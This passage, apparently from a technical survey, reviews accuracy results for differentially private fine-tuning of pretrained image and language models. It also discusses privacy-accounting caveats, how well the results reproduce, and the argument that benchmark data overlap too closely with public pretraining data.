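| ImageNet | JFT-4B, NFNet-F3 | 83.8% | 84.4% | 85.6% | 86.0% | 86.7% | 88.5% |
| Places-365 | JFT-300M, NF-ResNet-50 | – | – | – | – | 55.1% | 57.0% |

(De's more detailed table, quoted earlier, has 94.8% and 96.6% for CIFAR-10 at ε = 1 and ε = 8.)

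At ε = 0.1 the ImageNet model still reached 77.6%, slightly more than an ordinary ResNet-50 trained without privacy. Pretraining also made accuracy much less sensitive to the privacy budget. On CIFAR-10, tightening ε from 8 to 1 lowered accuracy by 2 points for the pretrained network and by almost 25 points for a network trained from scratch. The formal guarantee at ε = 8 is weak, but the pretrained models are also reasonably accurate at budgets small enough to give a meaningful one.

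Most of the improvement on ImageNet came from better pretrained networks. An NF-ResNet-50, a 50-layer network without batch normalization, reached 75.4% at ε = 8 after pretraining on JFT-300M, and a 200-layer version reached 79.9%. Much larger batches raised that to 81.3%, pretraining on JFT-4B to 82.2%, and the switch to NFNet-F3 to 86.7%. In all of the fine-tuning experiments by De's team, a stronger pretrained network gave a more accurate private model, even when it had more weights to add noise to.

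### Fitting only the final layer

If a network learns most of what it needs in pretraining, private training might need very little access to the private data. Mehta, Kurakin and colleagues tested an extreme case of this in *Large Scale Transfer Learning for Differentially Private Image Classification* (May 2022). They pretrained a Vision Transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of small patches, on JFT-4B, then trained only its final layer, for a single step, using all 1.28 million ImageNet images at once. Accuracy was 81.7% for any ε between 4 and 10. The first version of De's paper, which appeared shortly before, had reported 81.1% at ε = 8 after about 2,500 passes over the data.

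The single step worked only because the final layer's weights started at or very near zero. With the usual random start, the model did no better than guessing. After one step from zero, the weights equal the noisy update multiplied by the step size. Changing the step size multiplies every class's score by the same number, which leaves the model's answer unchanged, so the step can be as small as desired. Random starting weights are added to the update and outweigh it when the step is small.

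Larger networks lost less accuracy from private training in these experiments. Mehta's team compared private training of the final layer with the best non-private training of the same layer. The private model was 10.6 points less accurate for their smallest Vision Transformer, 7.5 for the next size and 6.2 for the largest. Pretraining the largest on JFT-4B instead of JFT-300M reduced the gap to 5.9 points.

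In November 2022, Mehta, Krichene and colleagues, in *Differentially Private Image Classification from Features*, replaced DP-SGD altogether. When only the final layer is trainable, each image is just a fixed list of features x, and fitting the layer is an old statistical problem with better tools than gradient descent. One of their methods is a form of least-squares regression, which has an exact solution. The weights for class j are

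θⱼ = (Aⱼ + αG + λI)⁻¹ bⱼ

Here bⱼ is the sum of the feature vectors x of the images in class j, Aⱼ is the sum of x·xᵀ over the same images, and G is the sum of x·xᵀ over all images. The constants α and λ are settings, and I is the identity matrix. The trainer clips each feature vector, adds noise once to each sum, and solves the equation.

This uses the privacy budget efficiently because each image contributes to only a few of the statistics. An image of a dolphin contributes to G, and to A and b for "dolphin" only, so the noise doesn't have to grow with the number of classes. In the more common logistic regression, the same image affects the weights of all 1,000 classes, and the noise has to cover all of them. Mehta's team found logistic regression more accurate without privacy and least squares more accurate with it, especially when ε was below 1. For larger ε, they built a hybrid that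 keeps the logistic loss but corrects its steps with one noisy copy of G, shared between all classes and steps.

| Private data | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.1 | ε = 1 | ε = 8 | No privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 97.4% | 98.4% | 98.8% | 98.9% | 98.9% |
| ImageNet | 82.4% | 84.3% | 86.8% | 88.0% | 88.9% |

All of these networks were pretrained on JFT, and all except the non-private ones satisfy differential privacy for the fine-tuning images. In the left-hand column, ε = 0.01, which means, ignoring δ, that adding or removing one image changes the probability of any outcome by at most 1%, yet the model still gets 82.4% on ImageNet. This is possible because ImageNet has nearly 1,300 images per class, and a pattern that hundreds of images share survives noise that hides any one of them. The result also implies the pretrained features already separated ImageNet's categories very well, so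 the model had little left to learn from the private images beyond which features go with which label. Supporters can read that as a success for the method, and critics as a sign that the test was too easy.

*Unlocking Accuracy and Fairness in Differentially Private Image Classification* (Berrada, De and colleagues, 2023) raised the ImageNet record again with a larger network, NFNet-F7+, which has 947 million weights. After pretraining on JFT-4B and private training of the final layer, it reached 86.8% accuracy at ε = 1 and 88.5% at ε = 8. The smaller NFNet-F3 reached 87% at ε = 8 in the same study.

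Their results on Places-365 are also useful because they don't all depend on Google's internal data. An NFNet-F3 pretrained on JFT-4B got 58.2% at ε = 8, against 60.8% for the same network without privacy. Replacing JFT-4B with ImageNet-21K, a public collection of 14 million images, lowered the private accuracy to 56.6%. They couldn't make the same comparison on ImageNet, because ImageNet-21K contains ImageNet. They also reported accuracy close to that of non-private models on chest X-rays, which look much less like the pretraining images.

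### Two meanings of "the gap"

De's team reported that their best private ImageNet model reached 86.7% accuracy, 1.8 points below the same pretrained NFNet-F3 fine-tuned without privacy (88.5%) and 4.3 points below the best non-private model of the time (91.0%). The private model made about 16% more errors than the non-private NFNet-F3 and nearly 50% more than the best model.

The smaller figure estimates how much accuracy an organisation that already has a pretrained network would lose by fine-tuning it with privacy rather than without. The larger one is how much accuracy users give up compared with the best system they could have had. It includes differences unrelated to privacy, such as a better network or more computing power, as well as some that privacy causes. For instance, privacy rules out networks with batch normalization and makes it slow to train every layer. On one network, De's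 team measured DP-SGD as about nine times slower per step than ordinary training.

For ImageNet, the comparisons with the same network look like this:

| Team and date | Public data | ε | Private | Same network, no privacy | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurakin and colleagues, February 2022 | Places-365 | 10 | 47.9% | 75% | 27 |
| Mehta and colleagues, May 2022 | JFT-4B | 4–10 | 81.7% | 86.9% | 5.2 |
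| De and colleagues, 2022 | JFT-4B | 8 | 86.7% | 88.5% | 1.8 |
| Mehta and colleagues, November 2022 | JFT | 8 | 88.0% | 88.9% | 0.9 |
| Berrada and colleagues, August 2023 | JFT-4B | 8 | 88.5% | 89.9% | 1.4 |

By this measure, the record set by Berrada's team was a step back. At ε = 8, their model was half a point more accurate than the one from Mehta's team, but it lost more accuracy to privacy. The gap in losses was wider at ε = 1, where both models reached 86.8% but Berrada's lost 3.1 points and Mehta's lost 2.1. The higher accuracy at ε = 8 came from a stronger pretrained network, as did most of the progress between 2022 and 2023, so private training methods should be compared on the same pretrained network.

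A weak non-private baseline can also make the accuracy lost to privacy look too small. The 86.9% in the table for May 2022 comes from training only the final layer. When Mehta's team trained every layer of that network without privacy, accuracy rose to 88.7%, which widens the difference to 7.0 points. On Places-365, De's team trained only the final layer and got 54.4% with privacy and 54.5% without, so privacy seemed to reduce accuracy very little. But training all the layers raised the non-private model to 57.0% and the private one only to 55.1%. In that experiment, privacy reduced accuracy by keeping the features from adapting, which a comparison limited to the final layer would have missed. The best non-private model on that dataset got 60.7%.

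The change since 2016 is large even by the least favourable of these comparisons. Many organisations could use a private model that makes 16% more errors than its non-private counterpart, but not a model with 47.9% accuracy.

### How well the gains reproduce

Bao and Bindschaedler are the main source of independent checks. All eleven techniques they re-ran matched the original papers' results in the original settings, but only seven kept their full advantage in other settings. The weaker papers tended to report a single run, test on few tasks, or fail to isolate the effect of each change.

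Single runs are especially unreliable because DP-SGD adds fresh random noise every time, so a lucky run can look like a new record. Bao and Bindschaedler recommend repeating runs and using paired t-tests, which check whether one method beats another consistently across matched runs. Repeating runs takes a long time because private training is slow.

Seven out of eleven isn't a success rate for public pretraining, though, because the eleven papers the study cites for claims of record results include recipes for training from scratch, such as those of Klause and Sander, as well as fine-tuning methods such as Cattan's. The study measures whether each technique beats its own baseline, not whether pretraining helps, and the gains are often small. Pretraining itself has a much larger effect, adding tens of points on CIFAR-10 and more than 50 on ImageNet.

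Several teams have found that larger effect. De's team used convolutional networks and DP-SGD, while Mehta's used Vision Transformers with other optimizers and, later, regression. The two teams reached similar accuracy on ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, Tramèr and Boneh, De's team and Cattan's team all got above 92% after pretraining on ImageNet. Zhiqi Bu and colleagues got 96.7% at ε = 1 in 2022 with a Vision Transformer, also pretrained on ImageNet. De's team ran each CIFAR-10 setting five times, and the standard deviation was only 0.06 to 0.15 points. Their ImageNet figures are less certain because they come from limited tuning with a single random seed.

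The reported privacy budgets also need checking. De's team acknowledge that their accountant assumed random sampling while their code shuffled the data and went through it in order, the mismatch that Ertan and van Dijk warn about. The effect could be substantial with their ImageNet settings, where 1,000 steps of 262,144 images make about 206 passes over the data. Berrada's team list a noise level of σ = 4.38 for the same batch size, number of steps and ε. With that noise, a calculation that leaves out the privacy gained from random sampling guarantees an ε of about 20 rather than 8. The true value may be lower, but 8 isn't proven for shuffled batches.

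The results of Mehta's team don't have this weakness, because their single-step model and regression methods use every image at every step and so involve no sampling. Their accuracies of 88.0% at ε = 8 and 86.8% at ε = 1 are therefore the most reliable of the high ImageNet figures, at least in their privacy accounting.

Berrada's team also attacked their own training code to look for errors. For each combination of ε and dataset size, they trained a million small classifiers on handwritten digits, half of them with one extra blank image in the training set, and tried to tell the two halves apart. At a stated ε of 8, the attack showed that the true value was at least 2.2 with 60,000 training images and at least 4.3 with 100. Both bounds are consistent with the stated ε, though an attack like this can only reveal errors and can't prove that the code is correct.

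Researchers outside Google can't reproduce the best ImageNet or CIFAR-10 results from scratch because Google has not released JFT. With public data alone, they can reproduce the CIFAR-10 results of De et al., which used ImageNet for pretraining, and the 56.6% accuracy on Places-365.

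## The accuracy reported in language tasks

Anyone can download the pretrained language models, unlike those behind the best image results, so outside researchers can repeat the main experiments. Two teams independently reached the first strong results in 2021. Li, Tramèr and colleagues (2021), in *Large Language Models Can Be Strong Differentially Private Learners*, mostly fine-tuned all of a model's weights. Yu, Naik and colleagues (2022), in *Differentially Private Fine-tuning of Language Models*, kept the pretrained weights fixed and trained a much smaller number of new ones. Both came within a few points of non-private fine-tuning.

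### Sentence classification with RoBERTa

For classification, both teams used RoBERTa, a model that Facebook pretrained on web text to predict missing words. The Base version has 125 million weights and the Large version 355 million. They fine-tuned it on four tasks from GLUE, a standard collection of English-language tests:

- **MNLI:** decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. It has about 392,000 training pairs, and guessing gets about 33%.
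- **QQP:** decide whether two questions from the website Quora ask the same thing (364,000 pairs).
- **QNLI:** decide whether a sentence contains the answer to a question (104,000 pairs).
- **SST-2:** decide whether a sentence from a film review is positive or negative (67,000 sentences).

One record is one labelled example. These are the accuracies for RoBERTa-Large:

| Method | ε | MNLI | QQP | QNLI | SST-2 | Average |
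|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, all weights | 3 | 86.4% | 86.4% | 90.8% | 93.0% | 89.2% |
| Li and colleagues, all weights | 8 | 87.0% | 87.5% | 91.1% | 93.8% | 89.9% |
| Yu and colleagues, new weights only | 1 | 86.8% | 85.2% | 88.0% | 93.1% | 88.3% |
| Yu and colleagues, new weights only | 6.7 | 87.8% | 87.4% | 90.8% | 95.3% | 90.3% |
| Yu and colleagues, with settings from Li's team | 6.7 | 89.0% | 88.4% | 92.4% | 95.3% | 91.3% |
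| No privacy | – | 90.2% | 92.2% | 94.7% | 96.4% | 93.4% |

The best private model is on average 2.1 points less accurate than ordinary fine-tuning, so it makes about a third more errors. The gap is about one point on MNLI and SST-2 and almost four on QQP. Reducing the privacy budget from ε = 6.7 to ε = 1 lowers average accuracy by only two points. The ε = 1 runs use a δ of about 1/N, roughly the largest value the usual rule of thumb allows, but a δ a thousand times smaller raises ε only to between 1.6 and 1.8.

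Part of this success came from rephrasing the task. Li and colleagues added a phrase such as "It is" and a blank after each review, and compared the probabilities of "awesome" and "terrible" in the blank. RoBERTa had filled in blanks throughout pretraining, so it didn't need a new final layer with random weights. This raised private accuracy on SST-2 by three to five points compared with adding such a layer.

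Training settings mattered even more. When Yu and colleagues privately fine-tuned all the weights of RoBERTa-Base, they got 53.1% accuracy on MNLI, against 87.6% without privacy. Li and colleagues got about 83% with the same model and method. They used larger batches and full-precision arithmetic, and traced earlier failures like this one to a bug in how the code handled low-precision numbers. They also found that the small batches and small step sizes of ordinary fine-tuning work badly under privacy, and that setting the clipping threshold low enough to clip almost every gradient helps.

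The stated privacy budgets omit some of the privacy loss from choosing hyperparameters. Li and colleagues tuned on one text-generation task and reused nearly the same hyperparameters elsewhere, so their classification results leave little privacy loss uncounted. Yu and colleagues chose among several sizes and learning rates for the weights they added, but their ε covers only a single run.

### LoRA and the number of trained weights

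The main method of Yu and colleagues was LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation. It leaves each pretrained weight matrix W₀ alone and adds a correction:

W = W₀ + L·R

If W₀ has a rows and b columns, then L has a rows and r columns, and R has r rows and b columns, where r is a small number such as 16. The trainer updates only L and R, which together have r(a + b) entries instead of ab. For a matrix of 1,024 by 4,096 with r = 16, that is about 82,000 trainable numbers instead of 4.2 million. In RoBERTa-Large, the new weights came to 0.94% of the model's size. If σ, C and B stay the same, the noise vector is then about a tenth as long as it would be for the whole model.

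Training starts with L·R = 0, so the model is initially identical to the pretrained one. Yu's team argued that LoRA protects what the model learned in pretraining because L and R, however noisy, can move the weights only along a small set of directions, whereas noise on every weight could erase that learning. LoRA was also faster and used less memory, taking 271 seconds and 6.1 GB for one pass over SST-2, compared with 715 seconds and 27.9 GB for DP-SGD on all weights.

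Whether LoRA is also more accurate is less clear. With matched settings, its average on RoBERTa-Large was 91.3%, against 88.6% for training all weights. But the 88.6% is a score that Li and colleagues got with the conventional new final layer. Their fill-in-the-blank version reached 89.9%, which cuts the difference to about 1.4 points. (Their ε = 8 is close to Yu's 6.7, because Yu's team used a tighter privacy accountant.)

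### Text generation with GPT-2

OpenAI pretrained GPT-2, a family of models released in 2019, to predict the next word of web text. Both teams fine-tuned it to turn tables into sentences. Each table in E2E, a dataset of about 42,000 examples, gives facts about a restaurant, such as its name, food and price range. DART has about 62,000 examples and is harder because it covers many subjects and includes tables from Wikipedia. Each record is a table with its description.

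The main score is again BLEU, which counts matching runs of one to four words and penalises output that is too short. Li and colleagues got these BLEU scores on E2E with the smallest GPT-2:

| Starting point and weights trained | ε = 3 | ε = 8 | No privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights, all trained | 15.5 | 24.2 | 65.7 |
| Pretrained, prefix only | 47.8 | 49.3 | 68.8 |
| Pretrained, LoRA | 58.2 | 63.4 | 69.7 |
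| Pretrained, all trained | 61.5 | 63.2 | 69.5 |

Ganesh's team used the ε = 8 comparison in their argument about valleys in the error surface. At ε = 3, pretraining adds 46 points, even more than at ε = 8. Without privacy it adds little, because 42,000 restaurant descriptions are enough for a model to learn the task from scratch.

Even so, the pretrained model at ε = 8 scores lower than the same network trained from random weights without privacy. Some private models do score higher than that non-private network, but they are larger. For example, GPT-2 Large reached 66.7 at ε = 6 in experiments by Yu and colleagues.

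The table also shows that training fewer weights does not always give better results. Prefix-tuning, which trains a short sequence of vectors placed before the input, trained about 10 million weights and scored lowest of the three pretrained methods. LoRA trained about 150,000 and did far better. Training all 125 million weights matched LoRA at ε = 8 and beat it at ε = 3.

Li's team also tested conversation. Persona-Chat has about 130,000 entries, each with a description of a speaker, the conversation so far, and the next reply. They measured perplexity, which is

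exp( −(1/N) · Σᵢ ln pᵢ ),

where pᵢ is the probability that the model gave to the i-th of N words or word pieces. A perplexity of 17 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 17 equally likely options. Their best model was DialoGPT-medium, a GPT-2 model with further pretraining on Reddit conversations. At ε = 8 its perplexity was 16.8, which beat the 17.5 of the model that had won a 2018 competition on this dataset without privacy. The same DialoGPT without privacy reached 14.3. On a five-point scale, people rated its replies 3.09 at ε = 8 and 3.26 without privacy, a difference well inside the margin of error.

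The privacy unit in this test is one entry, and a single conversation can supply several.

Li's team also checked whether private fine-tuning stopped the model from memorising its training data. They inserted made-up restaurant entries ending in a random sequence of about five words, each from a list of ten, and repeated each entry ten times. They measured exposure, which is about 17 when the model ranks the true sequence above nearly all of the 100,000 alternatives. Exposure was 17.2 after ordinary fine-tuning and 1.3 after private fine-tuning at ε = 3.

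Training language models privately from scratch has improved since 2021, at least for companies with Google's resources. In *VaultGemma* (2025), Google researchers describe a billion-weight model they pretrained entirely under differential privacy, and acknowledge that it still trails non-private models. According to *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026), VaultGemma does about as well on standard benchmarks as GPT-2 XL, released in 2019.

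### Why larger models did better

In both papers, larger pretrained models were more accurate under privacy. Yu and colleagues also found that they usually lost less to it. On MNLI, the loss at ε = 6.7 was 4.1 points for RoBERTa-Base and 2.4 for RoBERTa-Large. For text generation with LoRA, the BLEU scores were:

| Model | Weights | E2E, ε = 6.0 | E2E, no privacy | DART, ε = 6.8 | DART, no privacy |
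|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 117 million | 63.8 | – | 38.5 | – |
| GPT-2 Medium | 345 million | 65.5 | 70.4 | 42.0 | 47.1 |
| GPT-2 Large | 774 million | 66.7 | 70.4 | 43.1 | 47.5 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1.5 billion | 66.1 | 69.4 | 43.8 | 48.1 |

On DART, the loss shrinks from 5.1 to 4.3 points as the model grows, mostly between Medium and Large. On E2E, BLEU stops improving after GPT-2 Large with or without privacy, although perplexity still falls slightly.

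Classical theory suggested that larger models would do worse under private training. If a trainer updates every weight with the same noise multiplier σ, clipping norm C and batch size B, the noise vector for GPT-2 XL is about 3.6 times as long as for GPT-2 Small. LoRA avoids most of this increase, so training all the weights is a tougher test. Li and colleagues did this with four sizes of GPT-2 and three sizes of classifier, and the larger models still performed better. The team tuned the settings on the smallest model in each family and reused them for the rest, so the comparison didn't favour the larger models.

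The finding that gradients occupy few directions could explain why a larger model need not do worse, but not why it should do better. To explain the improvement, Yu and colleagues cite earlier research without privacy, which found that larger language models can be fine-tuned well by adjusting fewer independent directions than smaller ones. They didn't test whether this holds under differential privacy.

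A simpler explanation is that the larger models were also better pretrained, so they had less left to learn from the private data. Li and colleagues note in their 2022 paper on gradient directions that a pretrained model's quality correlates with its size. These studies can't separate the effects of size and pretraining quality, because none compared a large, poorly pretrained model with a small, well pretrained one. This explanation also fits the image results in which a stronger pretrained network always gave a better private model. Yu's team acknowledge that the trend might reverse, since models that seemed large in 2021 may have been too small for the extra noise to outweigh the benefits.

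### Newer models and methods, 2025 and 2026

Research since then has mostly focused on reducing the computation needed for private fine-tuning or raising accuracy by another point or two. Dadsetan and Rudzicz (2025), in *Re-examining low-rank adaptation for private LLM fine-tuning*, argue that GLUE scores at a fixed ε have largely stopped improving, so they aimed to reach the same scores in fewer training steps. They tested RoBERTa on GLUE, and Qwen and Llama models of up to 4 billion weights on E2E and DART.

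The method removes some of the noise from each gradient before the model uses it. It treats the gradient for a weight matrix with m rows and n columns as a sum of a few strong patterns, each with strength λ. If the noise in every entry has standard deviation s, a pattern is detectable only when λ is greater than about s·(mn)^¼, and the noise makes detectable patterns look stronger than they are. The method estimates their true strengths and discards what looks like pure noise. It adds no privacy loss because it uses only gradients that already have noise. It takes less than 1% of training time and significantly speeds up training.

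They also found that, with a clipping threshold of 10, RoBERTa-Base ended with a similar error on SST-2 whether or not they added noise to the clipped gradients, though it trained more slowly with noise. Some of the remaining accuracy loss may therefore come from clipping, but they don't claim to have shown this.

Memory also limits private fine-tuning, because clipping requires the length of each example's gradient and storing every gradient in full takes too much space. Li and colleagues used a formula they called ghost clipping to calculate the length without building the gradient. For a text of T tokens (words or word pieces), it needs about T² numbers per layer, which takes little memory for short sentences but a lot for long documents. Ullah, Aketi and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient DP-SGD for LLMs with Randomized Clipping*, instead estimate the gradient's length with about 32 random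 projections, so memory grows in proportion to T. They adjust the privacy calculation for the estimation error. When they fine-tuned the 1-billion-weight Llama 3.2 to classify, summarise and answer questions about long texts, their method performed as well as standard DP-SGD and used up to 40% less memory. Because both methods are private, the comparison gives little information about the gap between private and ordinary fine-tuning.

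Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Differentially Private Subspace Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models*, reported the smallest gaps. They fine-tune RoBERTa-Base briefly, record how its weights move, and extract the 32 or 64 main directions of movement. Then they run DP-SGD with noise only in those directions. At ε = 4, their main results were between 0.4 and 1.8 points below ordinary fine-tuning, and at ε = 1 they were almost the same. These numbers need care, because the choice of directions also uses data:

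| RoBERTa-Base, ε = 4 | SST-2 | IMDB | QNLI | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No privacy | 95.1% | 94.2% | 92.5% | 87.8% |
| Main results | 93.2% | 93.5% | 92.1% | 86.8% |
| Directions taken from another dataset | 90.1% | 90.9% | – | – |
| Directions found with privacy, ε = 3 of the 4 | 78.9% | 86.0% | 65.7% | 35.8% |

Accuracy on MNLI fell to about the level of guessing when the directions were found under differential privacy, as the formal guarantee for the whole method requires. The main results therefore seem to use directions found without noise, apparently from the same dataset. If so, ε = 4 doesn't cover everything the model learned from the private records.

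The fair figures are those that use directions from another dataset, and they are three to five points below ordinary fine-tuning. Even these come from a favourable case, in which film reviews supplied the directions for other film reviews. The baselines are also weak. When Zheng's team trained all the weights privately, they got 33.5% on MNLI, while Li and colleagues had reached 82.5% at ε = 3 with the same model. Zheng's team used batches of 32, far smaller than those that work well in private training.

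Sha, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *DP-SelFT*, choose which layers to train, and account for the privacy loss of choosing:

1. Ask a commercial chatbot for generic texts, using a prompt such as "write a movie review" that contains no private data.
2. Let each private record vote for the generated text most similar to it, add noise to the counts, and keep the texts with the most votes. Label them by a second noisy vote. Together the votes use ε = 0.3.
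3. Try different sets of layers on this artificial dataset, with the worst disturbance of the same size as the privacy noise, and keep the set that does best.
4. Train those layers, 15 by default, on the private data with the remaining budget.

The third step addresses a weakness of ordinary selection methods, which look for the layers that help most when updates are accurate. The analysis gives an upper bound on the error after one private step, with a noise term proportional to d·σ²C², where d is the number of trained weights. Freezing a layer removes its share of that term but also stops the layer from learning.

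Across four tasks with RoBERTa-Large, their best version beat the strongest competing method by 1.0 point at ε = 1, 1.3 at ε = 5 and 0.7 at ε = 10. Bao and Bindschaedler found that gains this small don't always carry over to new settings. The averages, between 74.5% and 76.7%, are lower than the 2021 scores, but they come from only 1,024 training examples per task, and one task, SST-5, asks for five grades of sentiment instead of two. The main comparison has no non-private run on the same 1,024 examples, so it doesn't measure the remaining gap between private and non-private accuracy.

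*Privacy Enhanced PEFT* (2026) changes LoRA in a different way and reports lower perplexity than standard LoRA on Enron emails and newspaper text. In the same experiments, training all the weights worked best without privacy but lost much of its advantage under DP-SGD. The clearest estimate of how much privacy reduces accuracy on GLUE is still the 2.1-point gap that Yu and colleagues reported for RoBERTa-Large, a model released in 2019.

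### Which scores could come from pretraining alone

The main tables in the 2021 papers don't give zero-shot accuracy, the score of a pretrained model at ε = 0. Comparing the older results with those of Sha and colleagues gives a rough idea of how much the private data contributed. These are accuracies for RoBERTa-Large at ε = 1:

| Task | 1,024 private examples (Sha and colleagues) | Full private dataset (Yu and colleagues) |
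|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 94.2% | 93.1% (67,000 examples) |
| QQP | 78.6% | 85.2% (364,000 examples) |
| MNLI | 77.0% | 86.8% (392,000 examples) |

The training recipes differ, so differences of a point or two mean little. On SST-2, about 65 times as much private data made no visible difference. RoBERTa had probably learned to tell praise from criticism in pretraining, and the private examples may have taught it little more than how to give its answer. Of these scores, the one on SST-2 is the most plausibly explained by pretraining alone. On MNLI, the larger dataset added almost ten points, so a good part of that score must come from the private examples.

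Li and colleagues found another sign of this on SST-2. They tried different pairs of words for the blank, and pairs with higher zero-shot accuracy gave private models that were one or two points more accurate. Without privacy, the choice of words made no significant difference, because ordinary fine-tuning could make up for low initial accuracy.

The E2E scores are harder to attribute to pretraining alone. Pretraining taught GPT-2 English and was essential, but the model still had to learn from the private examples how to turn a table into a description. When Li's team trained only the top two blocks of layers, BLEU was 26.9 at ε = 8, compared with 63.2 when they trained the whole network.

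The conversation results show how much it helps when the public data resemble the private task. GPT-2-medium and DialoGPT-medium have the same design, but DialoGPT was also pretrained on Reddit conversations. This extra pretraining lowered perplexity on Persona-Chat from 15.4 to 14.3 without privacy and from 20.7 to 17.6 at ε = 3, an improvement almost three times as large.

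## The argument that the benchmarks are too close to the public data

Extra pretraining on Reddit helped DialoGPT because Reddit conversations resemble the private ones in Persona-Chat. In *Position*, Tramèr, Kamath and Carlini (2022) argue that most results for private fine-tuning depend on this kind of resemblance, and that many sensitive applications will lack it. This criticism also applies to some of Tramèr's own earlier work, including the 2020 paper with Boneh and the language-model paper with Li. *Position* also objects that web data can themselves be sensitive and that large models make users send their data to a cloud service, but these objections are independent of the first. ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, published the paper in 2024.

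### The premises

The argument has four premises:

1. A benchmark is useful if progress on it predicts progress on the task people care about. For private learning, that task is training on sensitive data, such as medical records or messages.
2. In the standard benchmarks, the "private" dataset and the public one are samples of much the same kind of data, usually images or text from the web.
3. A model that has already learned that kind of data has little left to learn from the private examples, so its score mostly reflects the quality of its pretraining.
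4. In many real applications, the sensitive data will be unlike anything common on the public web.

If all four hold, high benchmark scores may reflect progress in ordinary representation learning (teaching networks useful features without privacy protection) and probably overstate how well the method would work on sensitive data. Readers can check the claims about the benchmarks against published work, but Tramèr and colleagues present the claim about sensitive data as a conjecture, and it is one.

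Overlap between the pretraining data and a benchmark often does no harm outside privacy research. ImageNet measures how well a system recognises everyday objects, and it matters little where the system learned to do so. But privacy researchers use CIFAR-10 only to judge a general method, since classifying its images doesn't require privacy, and they can learn little about the method from a test that pretraining has nearly solved. Tramèr and colleagues compare CIFAR-10 to MNIST, a set of handwritten digits that became too easy to measure progress reliably. The tricks that gained the last tenth of a point on MNIST often failed on harder datasets.

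### Overlap between the public and private datasets

CIFAR-10 is the clearest case. Its images come from TinyImages, a collection of 80 million small pictures from the web, and ImageNet's images also come from the web. Tramèr and colleagues point out that ImageNet covers every CIFAR-10 class. They call the labels identical, which is a little too strong, since ImageNet has over a hundred dog breeds but no single "dog" class. A network pretrained on ImageNet can therefore tell dogs from aeroplanes before private training begins. Private training mostly has to adjust it to low-resolution pictures, and De's team reduced even the difference in resolution by shrinking the ImageNet pictures to CIFAR-10's size before pretraining.

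"Deep Learning with Differential Privacy", which introduced DP-SGD in 2016, considered the problem and argued that the images and classes of CIFAR-100, its public dataset, differ from CIFAR-10's. Later papers moved to larger public datasets and, according to Tramèr and colleagues, did not address it.

De's team and Mehta's team pretrained on JFT as the public data and treated ImageNet as the private data, even though any researcher can download ImageNet and only Google has JFT. The two datasets are also very similar, and JFT contained copies of some ImageNet pictures.

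Another difficulty is that researchers don't agree on what counts as public data. For private training on CIFAR-10 alone, Tramèr and colleagues list these public sources:

- CIFAR-100, with or without its labels
- ImageNet, with or without its labels
- 2,000 random ImageNet images
- a single picture of 600 × 225 pixels, designed for pretraining

Two CIFAR-10 results at the same ε may therefore differ because of the private training method, the public data or both.

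Tramèr and colleagues make the same complaint about language models, which researchers pretrain on web text and then fine-tune on more web text. The evidence for the complaint is weaker here, because private examples clearly contributed to the scores on MNLI and on turning restaurant tables into text. The models still had a good deal to learn about those tasks, despite the overlap in style and vocabulary.

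### Removing copies doesn't remove the overlap

Two problems can make a benchmark too easy. Contamination means that the private examples are in the pretraining data. Distribution overlap means that the two datasets contain the same kind of example, even if they share none. If a photograph of a cat appears in both JFT and ImageNet, someone can delete it from JFT, but JFT will still contain many other photographs of cats, taken with similar cameras and posted on similar websites.

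Developers of large image models usually remove copies of benchmark images from their pretraining data. De and colleagues repeated their ImageNet experiments after removing copies that their first attempt had missed, and several results improved. They suspect this is because the cleaning also removed low-quality pictures. The copies evidently did not cause the high scores.

*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) measures contamination in CLIP, an image model that OpenAI trained on 400 million captioned web images. It uses a near-copy detector on 35 test datasets and compares CLIP's accuracy on each full dataset with its accuracy on the images that had no near-copy in the training data. The median overlap was 2.2%. Contamination rarely changed overall accuracy by more than 0.1 points, and the largest gain detected was 0.6 points. The detector may have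 missed some copies, and outsiders can't do a full check because the training data are not public, as *Multimodal CLIP Inference for Meta-Few-Shot Image Classification* (2024) notes.

CLIP therefore scores high on familiar images because its training distribution overlaps with the test distribution, and having seen the test images contributes little. Filtering out duplicates cannot remove this overlap.

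### Accuracy with no private data at all

A direct way to find out how much a benchmark owes to pretraining is to skip private training altogether and measure the pretrained model's zero-shot accuracy. CLIP makes this possible because it can classify images from a written description of each class. It has two networks, F for images and G for text, each of which produces a list of numbers of the same length. Pretraining adjusts them so that F(x) and G(y) are close when caption y belongs to image x and far apart when it doesn't. To classify a picture, the developer writes a phrase yⱼ for every class, such as "a photo of a cat", and picks the class with the largest value of

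F(x) · G(yⱼ)

This uses no CIFAR-10 training images, so the model is the same whether or not a given private record exists. M(D) and M(D′) are therefore identical, and the definition of differential privacy holds with ε = 0 and δ = 0.

CLIP's zero-shot accuracy on CIFAR-10 is 96.2%. For ImageNet, Pham, Dai and colleagues (2021), in *Combined Scaling for Zero-shot Transfer Learning*, reported 85.7% with BASIC-L, a larger model of the same type. These are the scores beside the results of private fine-tuning:

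| | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot, ε = 0 | 96.2% (CLIP) | 85.7% (BASIC-L) |
| Private fine-tuning, ε = 1 | 94.7% (De and colleagues) | 86.8% (Berrada and colleagues) |
| Private fine-tuning, ε = 8 | 96.7% (De and colleagues) | 88.5% (Berrada and colleagues) |

On CIFAR-10, a model that never trained on the private dataset beats private fine-tuning at ε = 1 and is half a point behind it at ε = 8. On ImageNet it is about one point behind at ε = 1. Tramèr and colleagues overstate the result when they say that BASIC-L matches the state of the art even against private models with much larger ε. BASIC-L beats De's ImageNet model at ε = 1 and narrowly at ε = 2, but not at ε = 4 or 8.

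The table doesn't measure what private training added, because the models in each column differ. De's CIFAR-10 network was pretrained only on downsampled ImageNet images, while CLIP was trained on 400 million captioned images. With better pretraining, private models easily outperform CLIP. For example, Mehta's team got 98.8% at ε = 1 after pretraining on JFT. BASIC-L has 3 billion weights, about three times as many as the network Berrada's team used.

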